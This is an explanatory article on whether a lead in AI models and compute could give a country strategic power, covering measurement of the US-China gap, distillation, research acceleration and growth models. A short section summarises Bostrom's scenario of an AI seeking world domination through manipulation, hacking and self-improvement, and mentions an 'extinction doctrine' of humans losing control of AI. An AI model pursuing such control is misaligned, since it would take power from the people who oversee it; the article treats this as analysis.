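# How a lead in AI could become strategic power without passing through the armed forces

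## What does it mean for an AI lead to become power without the armed forces?

An AI lead is the margin by which one country's best artificial intelligence models, and its capacity to run them, exceed another's. Such a lead could give a country power over others even if its soldiers made little use of the technology, although discussion of its value usually focuses on military uses such as drones, targeting and command systems. The country's economy could outgrow those of other countries, its intelligence agencies could read more of their secrets, its laboratories could design new weapons sooner, its messaging could sway their public opinion, and its companies could decide which of them may use the best models. Experts disagree about how far any of this could shift the balance of power, partly because they define "lead" and "power" differently.

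Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and only a few countries produce them. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, put American companies narrowly ahead, with China's top models only months behind. A lead depends as much on compute, the chips and data centers that train and run the models, as on model quality. Two countries with equally good models are still unequal if one can run a hundred times as many copies. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), proposes two measures of a country's compute. "National Inference Compute" is the sustained rate at which a country can produce model output of a given quality. "Compute Mobilization Latency" is the time between a government's decision to use computing for a national purpose and when that capacity comes online. A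 country with huge data centers scattered among private firms could have plenty of inference compute but be slow to use it in a crisis.

Much of the literature concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Definitions vary, but *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of its contributors had in mind a system that performs a general range of valuable tasks at or above human level, with some autonomy. An argument that assumes AGI may not hold for a country whose models are only a few months ahead of its rival's.

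The balance of power is the distribution among states of the ability to get their way and resist others. Power in this sense is a relationship between states, whereas an AI lead is a resource. Nye (2011), in *Power and Foreign Policy*, complained that many analysts confuse power with resources. David Baldwin argued in *Power Analysis and World Politics* that a claim about power must specify, or at least imply, who is influencing whom with respect to what. By that standard, a lead becomes power only through conversion, the step by which an AI capability changes what another state can or will do.

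A country can have enormous AI capacity without being able to turn it into national power. Pruet and colleagues roughly estimated that the United States had more than five million AI chips in early 2026, enough to generate in a single day several times as much text as all the books ever written. Yet they judged that this output could not, at that point, qualitatively change the foundations of a nation's power. Either the models were not capable enough or nobody had found the right way to use them.

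### The argument from adoption

Fielded military AI is AI built into the weapons, command systems or routine operations of armed forces. Many defense experts think that who benefits from AI depends on who fields it, and that fielding it depends mostly on organization. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military is "not predominantly dependent on the technology, but on the assimilation process". Others they interviewed also often named adoption as the decisive factor.

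This view draws on history. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee for the research organization RAND, Mitre (2025) cited Michael Horowitz's 2010 book on the diffusion of military power for the claim that the ability to adopt a technology has mattered more than being first to the breakthrough. Kahl and Mitre apply this to the United States, where they describe slow procurement, an official culture that resists change, and security agencies without early access to the latest models. They see China as having a structural advantage because the state mandates the fusion of civilian and military industry. A country could therefore have the best models and still lose the military competition. These findings are not independent, however, because Mitre's historical claim comes from Horowitz's book, and both Horowitz and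 Kahl were among the experts interviewed for the OpenAI paper.

Danzig was talking about the military, but some effects of AI run through other institutions. A few hundred specialists in an intelligence agency could use a new model to search foreign software for flaws without any army rewriting its doctrine. A laboratory could use it to design materials, a company to cut its costs, and a trade ministry to prepare for negotiations. Governments are also not the ones developing AI, which Mitre lists among the difficulties for Washington. Spending figures support his point. Pruet and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $100 billion for private American investment in AI in 2024, against about $140 billion that the Pentagon was to spend on research, development and testing in 2025. They conclude that governments will gain a way to speed up science from a civilian effort about as large as their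 own defense research.

Adoption still matters when the army is not involved. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) extends the argument to whole societies, saying that the country that gains a lasting economic and military advantage will be one that puts inventions into widespread use, and that it need not be the one with the most advanced models. Kahl and Mitre see American companies excelling in software but trailing China in manufacturing, where China leads the world in installing industrial robots. The early use of electricity is a warning. Pruet and colleagues recall that factories at first used it as a direct substitute for centralized mechanical power. Faster growth may therefore require about as much assimilation as a military overhaul would, although finding a flaw in a cipher may require almost none.

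Older technologies support the reply only in part. Pruet and colleagues argue that general-purpose advances and long economic shifts have often moved the balance of power more than particular weapons have. Their leading example is the marine chronometer, a clock made for commercial navigation that let sailors fix their longitude and so exposed countries that had been safe from European navies. But the threat still came from navies. The Haber-Bosch process, which they also mention, is closer to power without military adoption. It made German explosives production much less reliant on natural saltpeter, and because the change took place in the chemical industry, German gunners did not have to learn anything new.

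### From Bostrom's list to theories about states

The idea that abilities other than fighting could bring supreme power has a well-known source in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom, a philosopher, coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. He was writing about an AI that seeks control for itself. A post for an online reading group on the book, *Superintelligence 8*, summarizes the six "superpowers" he thought would matter most to it:

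- intelligence amplification, by which the AI improves itself
- strategizing, to reach distant goals and overcome opposition
- social manipulation, to win support and steer what people do
- hacking, to steal money, hardware and infrastructure
- technology research, to create military force and surveillance
- economic productivity, to pay for everything else

States also engage in hacking, persuasion, research and production, so the list applies to them easily, but the conclusion applies less well. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization, and a state whose rivals have models a few months older falls far short of that. However, a state already has territory, money, allies and an army, which Bostrom's AI would have to acquire. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom *Superintelligence 8* also quotes,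 disputed the premise that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom compared a supercomputer's relation to humans with a human's relation to a mouse, and Davis asked whether it might be more like an elephant's relation to a mouse.

Later writers applied the idea of decisive strategic advantage to countries. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the "dominance doctrine" and breaks it into steps. AI takes over most of the work of AI research, so a small lead starts to widen by itself. The leader then uses its far better AI to develop new technologies, until it can neutralize its opponents cheaply and at little risk. The survey contrasts this with an "extinction doctrine", in which humans lose control of the AI, and a "replacement doctrine", in which AI does much of people's work but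 leaves the geopolitical order intact. Many experts give weight to more than one doctrine. The forecasts of national dominance in the survey rely mostly on weapons, such as drone swarms, missile defenses and bioweapons, but also on industrial automation and hacking.

Mitre and his RAND colleague Joel Predd offered a more cautious scheme in February 2025, and it is the one Mitre presented to the Senate. They argued that AGI poses five hard problems for national security: sudden "wonder weapons", systemic shifts in the instruments of national power, nonexperts who gain the means to build dangerous weapons, AI systems that act as independent agents, and instability caused by the race to develop AGI.

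Wonder weapons and systemic shifts bear most directly on what a leading state could gain. A wonder weapon, such as a cyberattack that leaves its victim unable to answer in kind, favors whoever has it first. It need not look like a weapon. Mitre gave another example in a talk summarized in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), from SMA, a research program for the US defense community. The example was a tool that accurately predicts how complex situations will turn out, which a foreign ministry could use as well as a general staff. He added that no wonder weapon existed as of June 2025. A systemic shift favors the state that adopts AI widely and well. Mitre's illustrations are military, such as the contest between forces that hide and forces that search for them. His later work with Kahl is broader, and in July 2026 RAND described the competition as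 a "pentathlon" in which military power is one of five events, alongside the race to develop AGI, adoption in the economy, dominance of the global AI ecosystem, and the management of AI's risks.

The fifth problem, instability, complicates this because a lead can change what rivals do before anyone has converted it into power. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that an all-out race, driven by the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, poses serious risks to the United States. A rival that fears such an advantage may arm or attack even if the advantage does not exist.

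Pruet and colleagues name three pathways, based on what AI does for a state. The first is deterrence and the ability to project force, where they mainly ask whether AI will speed up the relevant science, for instance in ways that make submarines easier to detect. The second is the resources behind national power, where they ask whether a country with ten times its adversary's AI compute would make discoveries at a decisively faster pace. The third is a state's understanding of its surroundings, including whether secrets can be kept. They suggest that, in an extreme case, a model might reconstruct roughly what ministers said in private, without a spy or a leak.

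OpenAI sells the technology whose importance the paper asserts, and the paper's evidence is a mixture of published research and interviews, with few measurements of AI's effect on states. The paper acknowledges the uncertainty and declines to predict timelines. It describes three ways capability might respond to resources. Capability might improve gradually, so that a small lead gives a small advantage, or it might jump, so that a small lead could be decisive. Between these is "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in some narrow areas, such as cybersecurity, and ordinary in the rest. The value of a lead in spiky AI would depend on the area. It might transform code-breaking in a year when it did little for economic growth.

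### Where "non-military" blurs

No clean border separates the armed forces from other institutions. US Cyber Command is a military organization and the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, is an intelligence agency inside the Defense Department, but the same officer has usually led both. Los Alamos belongs to the civilian Department of Energy but designs nuclear warheads that the Navy and Air Force deploy. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, write that civilian and military uses of AI are also deeply integrated and often functionally identical, whereas nuclear technology occupies a narrow niche with infrastructure that outsiders can observe.

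The most workable way to draw the line is by where the AI is used. If a model helps a civilian laboratory design a warhead, and soldiers mount that warhead on an ordinary missile, the lead has had a military effect without fielded military AI. An intelligence agency that uses a model to steal another government's documents is not fielding military AI either, but a cyber command that uses the same model to shut down air defenses before a raid is. Some cases are hard to classify, since a flaw in a power grid's software may let an agency spy in peacetime and a military command cut the power in war. The armed forces also still matter when the lead works through other channels, because a rival may yield to economic pressure partly because it knows that military force backs it.

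### Four tests, and three sizes of shift

Four tests help to judge whether an AI lead gives a state power by one of these routes. Suppose a country's trade negotiators have a model that forecasts the worst terms the other side would accept.

The value of the lead depends on how much more the negotiators can do with their model than with older methods or a slightly weaker model, and on what the other side can learn from its own model. If a model from six months earlier forecasts nearly as well, most of the benefit comes from AI in general and little from the lead.

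Anyone who claims that an AI lead has become power should explain how the capability affects the other state. An accurate forecast, for example, is only information until it leads the other government to sign terms it would otherwise have refused, so the person making the claim should identify those terms.

The target might respond by guarding its data, varying its behavior, buying a comparable model from a third country, or walking away from the talks.

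The effect of a lead can outlast the lead itself. The forecasting advantage may vanish with the rival's next model, while a treaty signed in the meantime could bind for decades.

Results also differ in size. In a marginal shift, the leader gets somewhat better terms, or the same terms for fewer concessions, and no state rethinks its alliances. In a large shift, some states give up aims or partners but remain independent, much as Finland did during the Cold War, when it governed itself but shaped its foreign policy around Soviet wishes. Domination means that the leader can impose its will on every rival, even the strongest, and that none can reverse this.

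Decisive strategic advantage refers only to domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that the threshold depends on the era, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because the dominant state might have to be safe from every existing and future attack. James Fearon, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, argues that even a state with massive economic and conventional military advantages from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. The size of a shift thus depends on the target as well as the leader. The same lead could be a large shift for a small country that rents all its AI from abroad and a marginal one for a nuclear power with its own frontier models.

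## How long can a country keep an AI lead?

How much power a lead can bring depends partly on how long it lasts. By most measures, the American lead over China in 2026 amounts to months. *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War*, a June 2026 article from the Council on Foreign Relations, cites estimates that China's best models are roughly three to eight months behind the most advanced American ones. The range is wide partly because analysts use different tests. The gap in computing power is much larger and harder to close.

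### How analysts measure the gap

Analysts usually estimate the American lead over China by finding an earlier American model that performed about as well as today's best Chinese model, then counting the months between their releases. Judging whether two models perform about equally well is hard, because a model may be strong in one field and weak in another.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old. CAISI tested models in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and compared them using item response theory, a method from school testing. The method uses the results to estimate an ability score θ for each model and a difficulty score δ for each task. The model's chance of solving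 the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that equals one half when ability matches difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on CAISI's scale, and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. With that gap, GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving.

On the tests DeepSeek reported, the same model looked only about two months behind. CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included unpublished ones, which are harder for a developer to prepare for. The model came within three points of GPT-5.5 on published mathematics tests, but on an unpublished test of translating programs between programming languages, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. CAISI belongs to one side of the competition, but DeepSeek also admits to a lag, which its technical paper puts at three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the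 U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

Epoch AI, a research group, applies a similar method to a larger set of tests in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with the gap varying between four and 14 months. The gap varied even more in index points. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, estimates from Epoch's chart that it was roughly 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 that November. A lead can therefore almost disappear and then partly return within a year.

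The most debated Chinese model of 2026 was Kimi K3, which the start-up Moonshot AI announced in July. It is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) compared it with American models on two indexes. Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives most weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary ECI score.

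The gap was especially clear in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint British and American test in which models tried to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The most capable models ran code of their own choosing in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. Even so, followers have gained ground in this field. According to UK AISI figures reported in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), the leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

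Press reports often give percentages instead. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) relays a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap fell from 9% in May to 6% in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put it at around 3% in October. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) covers a Stanford report that found the gap largely closed. These figures are compatible with a lag of several months, because many tests have a maximum score, and two models near the top look almost equal even if one is much better at harder work.

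A government that wants to use its lead needs to estimate how long its rival will take to match its current AI. scaling01 made such an estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic released to selected users in April 2026. The central estimates were just under nine months for the two fastest-improving Chinese companies, Moonshot and Z.AI, and 11 months for the overall Chinese trend. Both are well above the backward-looking figure of about five months, though they rely on extrapolated trends and an estimated score for Mythos Preview.

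### The gap in compute

China is much further behind in computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a directory entry based partly on satellite images and company disclosures, puts the site at 81,000 "H100-equivalents". ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that analysts calculate a chip's H100-equivalents by dividing its peak operations per second by those of Nvidia's H100. The unit is rough because real output also depends on memory and how well the chips work together.

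Two sites are too few to compare two countries, but national figures show a similar pattern. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, the United States had about 75% of the world's AI cluster performance in May 2025, five times China's 15%.

Chinese factories will struggle to close this gap. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of that memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplied together, the 2028 figures imply that Huawei will produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia.

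Chinese companies can also obtain foreign chips, so the gap depends partly on US policy. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exports of three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until at least 2028 or 2029. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists chip smuggling and remote use of foreign hardware as other ways around the shortage. In November 2026 Washington tightened the rules on remote use with license requirements meant to limit Chinese companies' access to large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses all overseas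 computing.

### What erodes a lead

Chinese companies have stayed within months of the leaders despite having far less compute, partly because following takes fewer resources than leading. Published papers spread methods, other developers can build on open-weight models, and a rival's success shows which ideas are worth funding. OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, in September 2024. DeepSeek released its own, R1, four months later.

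Distillation is a more direct form of copying. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains a new model to produce similar answers. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls this a widely accepted industry technique. American companies object to developers who use it in breach of their terms of service or hide who they are. According to SCSP, Anthropic said that four Chinese companies used about 49,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models. The counts are Anthropic's own, and it competes with the companies it accuses.

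In a September 2026 advisory, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. Analysts cited in Osmonbekov's *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (2026) do not see distillation as the only explanation for China's progress. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), a US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

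The available evidence suggests that distillation helps but doesn't show how much. According to The Business Times, one person told reporters that better safeguards against distillation had partly caused the delay to Z.AI's next flagship model. But DeepSeek accounts for only about 150,000 of the exchanges that Anthropic reported, yet in spring 2026 CAISI rated DeepSeek's V4 the most capable Chinese model it had tested. SCSP also acknowledges real Chinese engineering gains and warns that test scores cannot separate these from gains made by copying.

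Distillation may also pass on skills unevenly. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* treats Kimi K3's weak hacking results as support for the accusations against Moonshot. The results may be weak because a copied model learns only from the answers it is given, and safeguards on the public versions of American models restrict help with hacking. If so, a leading country could keep an advantage in hacking longer than one in ordinary programming.

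Theft and the movement of staff are harder to measure. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists espionage and returning researchers among the American sources of Chinese capability. A thief who copied a model's parameters would have the whole model at once, whereas distillation produces an imitation. Staff who move take other knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed. Segal notes that China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers while the United States attracts the most talented, so a change in where they choose to work could move both skill and know-how.

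Falling prices make any particular advantage shorter-lived, even if rivals copy nothing. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop. An ability that only a large company can afford one year may be within reach of a small state the next. The leader benefits from lower prices too, so they weaken its hold on older abilities more than its lead in the newest ones.

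### What could widen it

A country's lead would grow if AI sped up its research more than its rivals'. METR, an independent evaluator, examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research likely caused most of the speed-up. The estimate covers one company, and much of the work that matters to a state is not well specified. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

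In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR used data from OpenAI to calculate that pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. Useful abilities may not be growing seven times faster, because no fixed rate converts loss into performance on real work.

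In an interview before these findings appeared, JS Denain, who leads Epoch AI's insights team, did not think the companies' published evidence strongly supported an imminent, self-sustaining acceleration (Lambert, 2026, *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*). METR's work makes a substantial speed-up more credible, but it does not show that the process sustains itself. It also does not cover Chinese companies, which use AI in their research too. A speed-up in both countries would widen the gap less than one confined to the United States.

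Companies can also keep their best models to themselves. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview by February 24, 2026, six weeks before its limited release. Comparisons of released models do not count such periods. Outsiders cannot distill a model they cannot query, although someone could still steal it.

Compute may matter more as AI does more of the research. A laboratory cannot quickly hire ten times as many human scientists, but it can run ten times as many copies of an AI researcher if it has enough chips for them and their experiments. America's advantage in compute could then widen its lead in models more than it has so far.

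### What a six-month lead is worth

If one country starts six months ahead of another and both continue at today's pace, the lead stays equal to six months of progress at that pace.

Now suppose AI makes the leader's research four times faster, the rival's research does not speed up, and nothing leaks. Over the next six months, the leader makes 24 months' worth of progress and the rival makes six. The lead grows from six months' worth of progress to 6 + 24 − 6 = 24 months' worth.

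A backward-looking estimate would not show the change. The rival would have just reached the leader's position of six months earlier, so analysts would still report a six-month gap. At its own pace, however, the rival would need two years to reach the leader's current position. Something similar may already be affecting the published figures. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by four months on average, or 8 ECI points. At the rate of 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured for the frontier after September 2024, 8 points would be about seven months of progress. The lag in months may therefore be shorter partly because the frontier is advancing faster.

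Copying shrinks the lead. If the rival can reproduce everything the leader has after a delay of three months, it is never more than three calendar months behind. But if the leader is moving at four times today's speed, those three months contain 12 months of progress at today's rate. The size of the lead, measured in progress, is therefore the leader's speed multiplied by the delay. The table shows the result after six months.

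| Speed of the leader's research | Nothing leaks | Rival copies after three months | Rival copies after one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 6 months' worth | 3 months' worth | 1 month's worth |
| Twice as fast | 12 months' worth | 6 months' worth | 2 months' worth |
| Four times as fast | 24 months' worth | 12 months' worth | 4 months' worth |

With a one-month delay, even a fourfold speed-up leaves the leader with a smaller lead than it started with. Real copying is less complete than in this example, and a rival with too little compute might be unable to run what it copied. But the example shows why secrecy can matter as much as speed. American companies have begun trying to prevent copying. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) describes how the three competitors share information to detect distillation.

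The same reasoning applies if the leader slows down, the case tilmanr and Schaeffer consider. A rival that relies on copying would catch up quickly and then have little left to copy, while one with its own strong research would keep advancing. The number of months between today's models does not show which kind of rival the leader faces.

### Why a lead in models need not be a lead in use

*Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, contrasts American companies' focus on frontier models with China's emphasis on open development and rapid deployment. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes Chinese national programs that push AI into manufacturing, health care, research and government services, even though the country's top models are several months or more behind. An older model may be good enough for a factory that uses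 AI to inspect parts, and a newer one won't help until the factory installs it.

A leader may also be unable or unwilling to let people use its best models. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

A country needs compute to run AI models as well as to develop them. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would match American models within the year, which did not happen on Epoch's index. It also argued that America's larger stock of chips would be a more important advantage than model quality. With fewer chips, China might have to ration its best model among laboratories, ministries and factories, even if that model were as good as America's.

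## Could AI-driven growth let one country outgrow its rivals?

A months-long lead in AI could have lasting effects if it made a country's economy grow faster than its rivals' for years afterwards. Nothing like this has happened yet. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found that AI's effects on American productivity appear small so far, and *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimated that building data centers had raised US GDP by only about 0.3%. The idea that one country could outgrow the others therefore rests on theories about what would happen after AGI, and particularly after robots can do physical work. Many economists expect growth to speed up much less than these theories imply.

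### How growth could speed up by itself

In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same constant rate, an economy eight times as large as the other stays eight times as large. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson argues that AGI could end this pattern.

Today, a country can use its income to buy more machines, but not to add many more workers. If AI and robots could do every kind of work, the country could also add labor by spending income on chips and robots. These would produce more output, which would pay for still more chips and robots. Growth would become superexponential, meaning that the growth rate would keep rising.

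Davidson illustrates this with a hyperbolic equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is an economy's output at the start, Y(t) is its output after t years, and k sets the strength of the feedback. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose k is 0.002 and two economies start with outputs of 25 and 15. The larger one initially grows at 5% a year (0.002 × 25) and the smaller one at 3%. After 10 years, the larger economy produces 25 / (1 − 0.5) = 50, and the smaller one produces 15 / (1 − 0.3) = 21.4.

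| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 15 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 50 | 21.4 | 2.3 |
| 18 | 250 | 32.6 | 7.7 |

After 20 years, the equation gives the larger economy infinite output. A real economy would run short of energy, materials or land long before that, so the equation can describe only a limited period.

The smaller economy follows the same path as the larger one, always about 13 years behind. The ratio of their sizes rises because economies grow more in 13 years as growth speeds up, just as a six-month lead in models is worth more when research speeds up. The leader ends up with almost all of the two countries' combined output only if growth becomes very fast. A country that is 50% larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead if both grow at 3%. If both economies eventually double every two years, those 14 years contain seven doublings, and the leader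 is 128 times as large.

Davidson calls the post speculative. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth much, and he deliberately leaves out whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

### Trade, copying and other obstacles

The equation treats each country as if it grew alone. But countries that trade with each other grow partly as a unit, so a bloc of smaller economies could keep up with a large one. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If all countries had the same AI and the others traded among themselves, they would outgrow the United States. Davidson therefore concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

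He thinks the United States could come to outproduce the rest of the world combined because of its lead in AI. He cites Britain, whose share of world output grew eightfold as it industrialized. The United States now produces about a third as much as the rest of the world, and if that ratio grew eightfold, to 8 to 3, it would produce roughly 70% of world output. The comparison is weak, because Britain started from about 1% and took some four centuries to reach 8%. A country that starts with a small share can multiply it many times without overtaking the rest of the world combined. An alliance would be an easier route, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

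Another difficulty is that no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and if the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Davidson replies that a leader might accept the loss. If a sudden break cut every country's output to a third, a leader that had produced more than half of the world's output would still do so. It could also threaten a break to negotiate better terms, or withdraw from trade gradually. In an economy that doubles every year, even a severe loss would not last long. But Davidson assumes that every country would lose the same share of its output. If the leader's growth depends on AI chips that it can no longer make, it could lose more than its former partners do.

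Davidson thinks the spread of technology to other countries is a more serious obstacle. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, as they can with AI models, and this helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States for long periods in the 20th century. A government could try to stop the copying, but its own companies would want to sell abroad. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn a great deal from work such as helping German manufacturers build better robots. German engineers could then study those robots and use them to build the next generation. To prevent this, the US government would have to ban sales that make Americans richer.

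According to Forethought, a country might make that effort in two situations. A small group might seize power and use obedient AI systems to control the government and the economy, or the United States and its allies might jointly exclude authoritarian countries, as they have begun to do with export controls on AI chips. Davidson considers the second situation more likely.

Copying may also be too slow to help followers catch up. If only the leader has very advanced AI, foreign engineers who take its products apart still work at human speed, and by the time they understand a robot, the leader may have replaced it. But if the followers' AI is nearly as good, it can speed up copying as well as invention. How much of a problem slowness is therefore depends on how far behind the followers' own AI is and whether they can rent the leader's.

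A bloc that outgrew everyone else would also set a dangerous precedent for its own members. If 51 of 100 equal parties can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of those 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresees this might refuse to join. Davidson suggests several reasons they might join anyway, including a willingness to take risks and new ways of making binding promises. He finds two others more convincing. A shared ideology could hold an alliance together, and a single country has a government that can stop part of it from breaking away.

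The post also considers resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that controlled the rest would have an enormous advantage. If each country claimed these resources in proportion to the size of its economy, the leader's share of world output would not rise. That share might become permanent, however, because followers that later matched the leader's technology would find the resources already taken.

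Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop the technology from spreading. Factories and robots would also have to multiply quickly. He estimates that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AGI, and faster as technology advanced. At one doubling a year, a six-month head start would give a country only about 40% more capital than an otherwise equal rival. For one country to outgrow the others, its lead would have to be longer than today's, or growth would have to become much faster.

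### When does a gap widen instead of closing?

Davidson does not calculate how much diffusion would stop the leader, but Sytsma's RAND model in *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) gives a condition for this. A decisive economic advantage is a state of competition in which the economic gap between leader and follower widens by itself until no policy open to the follower can restore the balance in time. Sytsma does not claim that the leader could then coerce other countries, which distinguishes the idea from Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage.

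The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks four gaps between them:

- technology (T), or how good each bloc's AI is
- deployment (D), or how much work the AI does in the economy
- hardware (H), or the capacity to run AI
- capital (K), or other productive assets, such as factories

Each gap is a logarithm, so zero means equality and 0.7 means that the leader has about twice as much. When there is enough hardware, the income gap equals 0.3K + 0.7(T + D). Once the leader's initial head start has faded, the gaps change each year as follows:

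- change in T = λ₁T + βD
- change in D = ρT + λ₂D
- change in H = μ × income gap + λ₃H

A negative λ means that a gap tends to close, for example because the follower copies the leader's methods. With a λ of −0.14, a gap halves in about five years if nothing else affects it. The other terms describe how one gap affects another. A bloc that deploys more AI gains more data and experience, which improves its AI, and β measures the strength of this effect. Similarly, ρ measures how strongly better technology leads to wider deployment, and μ measures how strongly extra income speeds up the building of hardware.

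These connections create two loops. In one, better AI is used more widely, which improves it further. In the other, the leader reinvests its higher income in hardware, which lets it run more AI, learn more from it and earn still more.

If hardware is plentiful and the technology gap would otherwise close, the deployment loop makes the gap widen when

βρ > λ₁λ₂

The left side multiplies the two cross-feedbacks, and the right side multiplies the two stabilizing forces. In Sytsma's "development flywheel" example, β and ρ are both 0.9, while λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.2. Suppose the leader is about 10% ahead in both technology and deployment, so that each gap is 0.1. The stabilizing forces shrink each gap by 0.02 a year, but the cross-feedbacks widen it by 0.09 a year, so the lead grows. This matches the condition, because 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 is greater than 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

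In the "scaling wall" example, learning from use is weak and advantages fade quickly: β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1, and λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.25. With both gaps at 0.1, the stabilizing forces shrink each gap at a rate of 0.025 a year, while the cross-feedbacks add only 0.005 to the technology gap and 0.01 to the deployment gap. The follower catches up because βρ (0.005) is less than λ₁λ₂ (0.0625).

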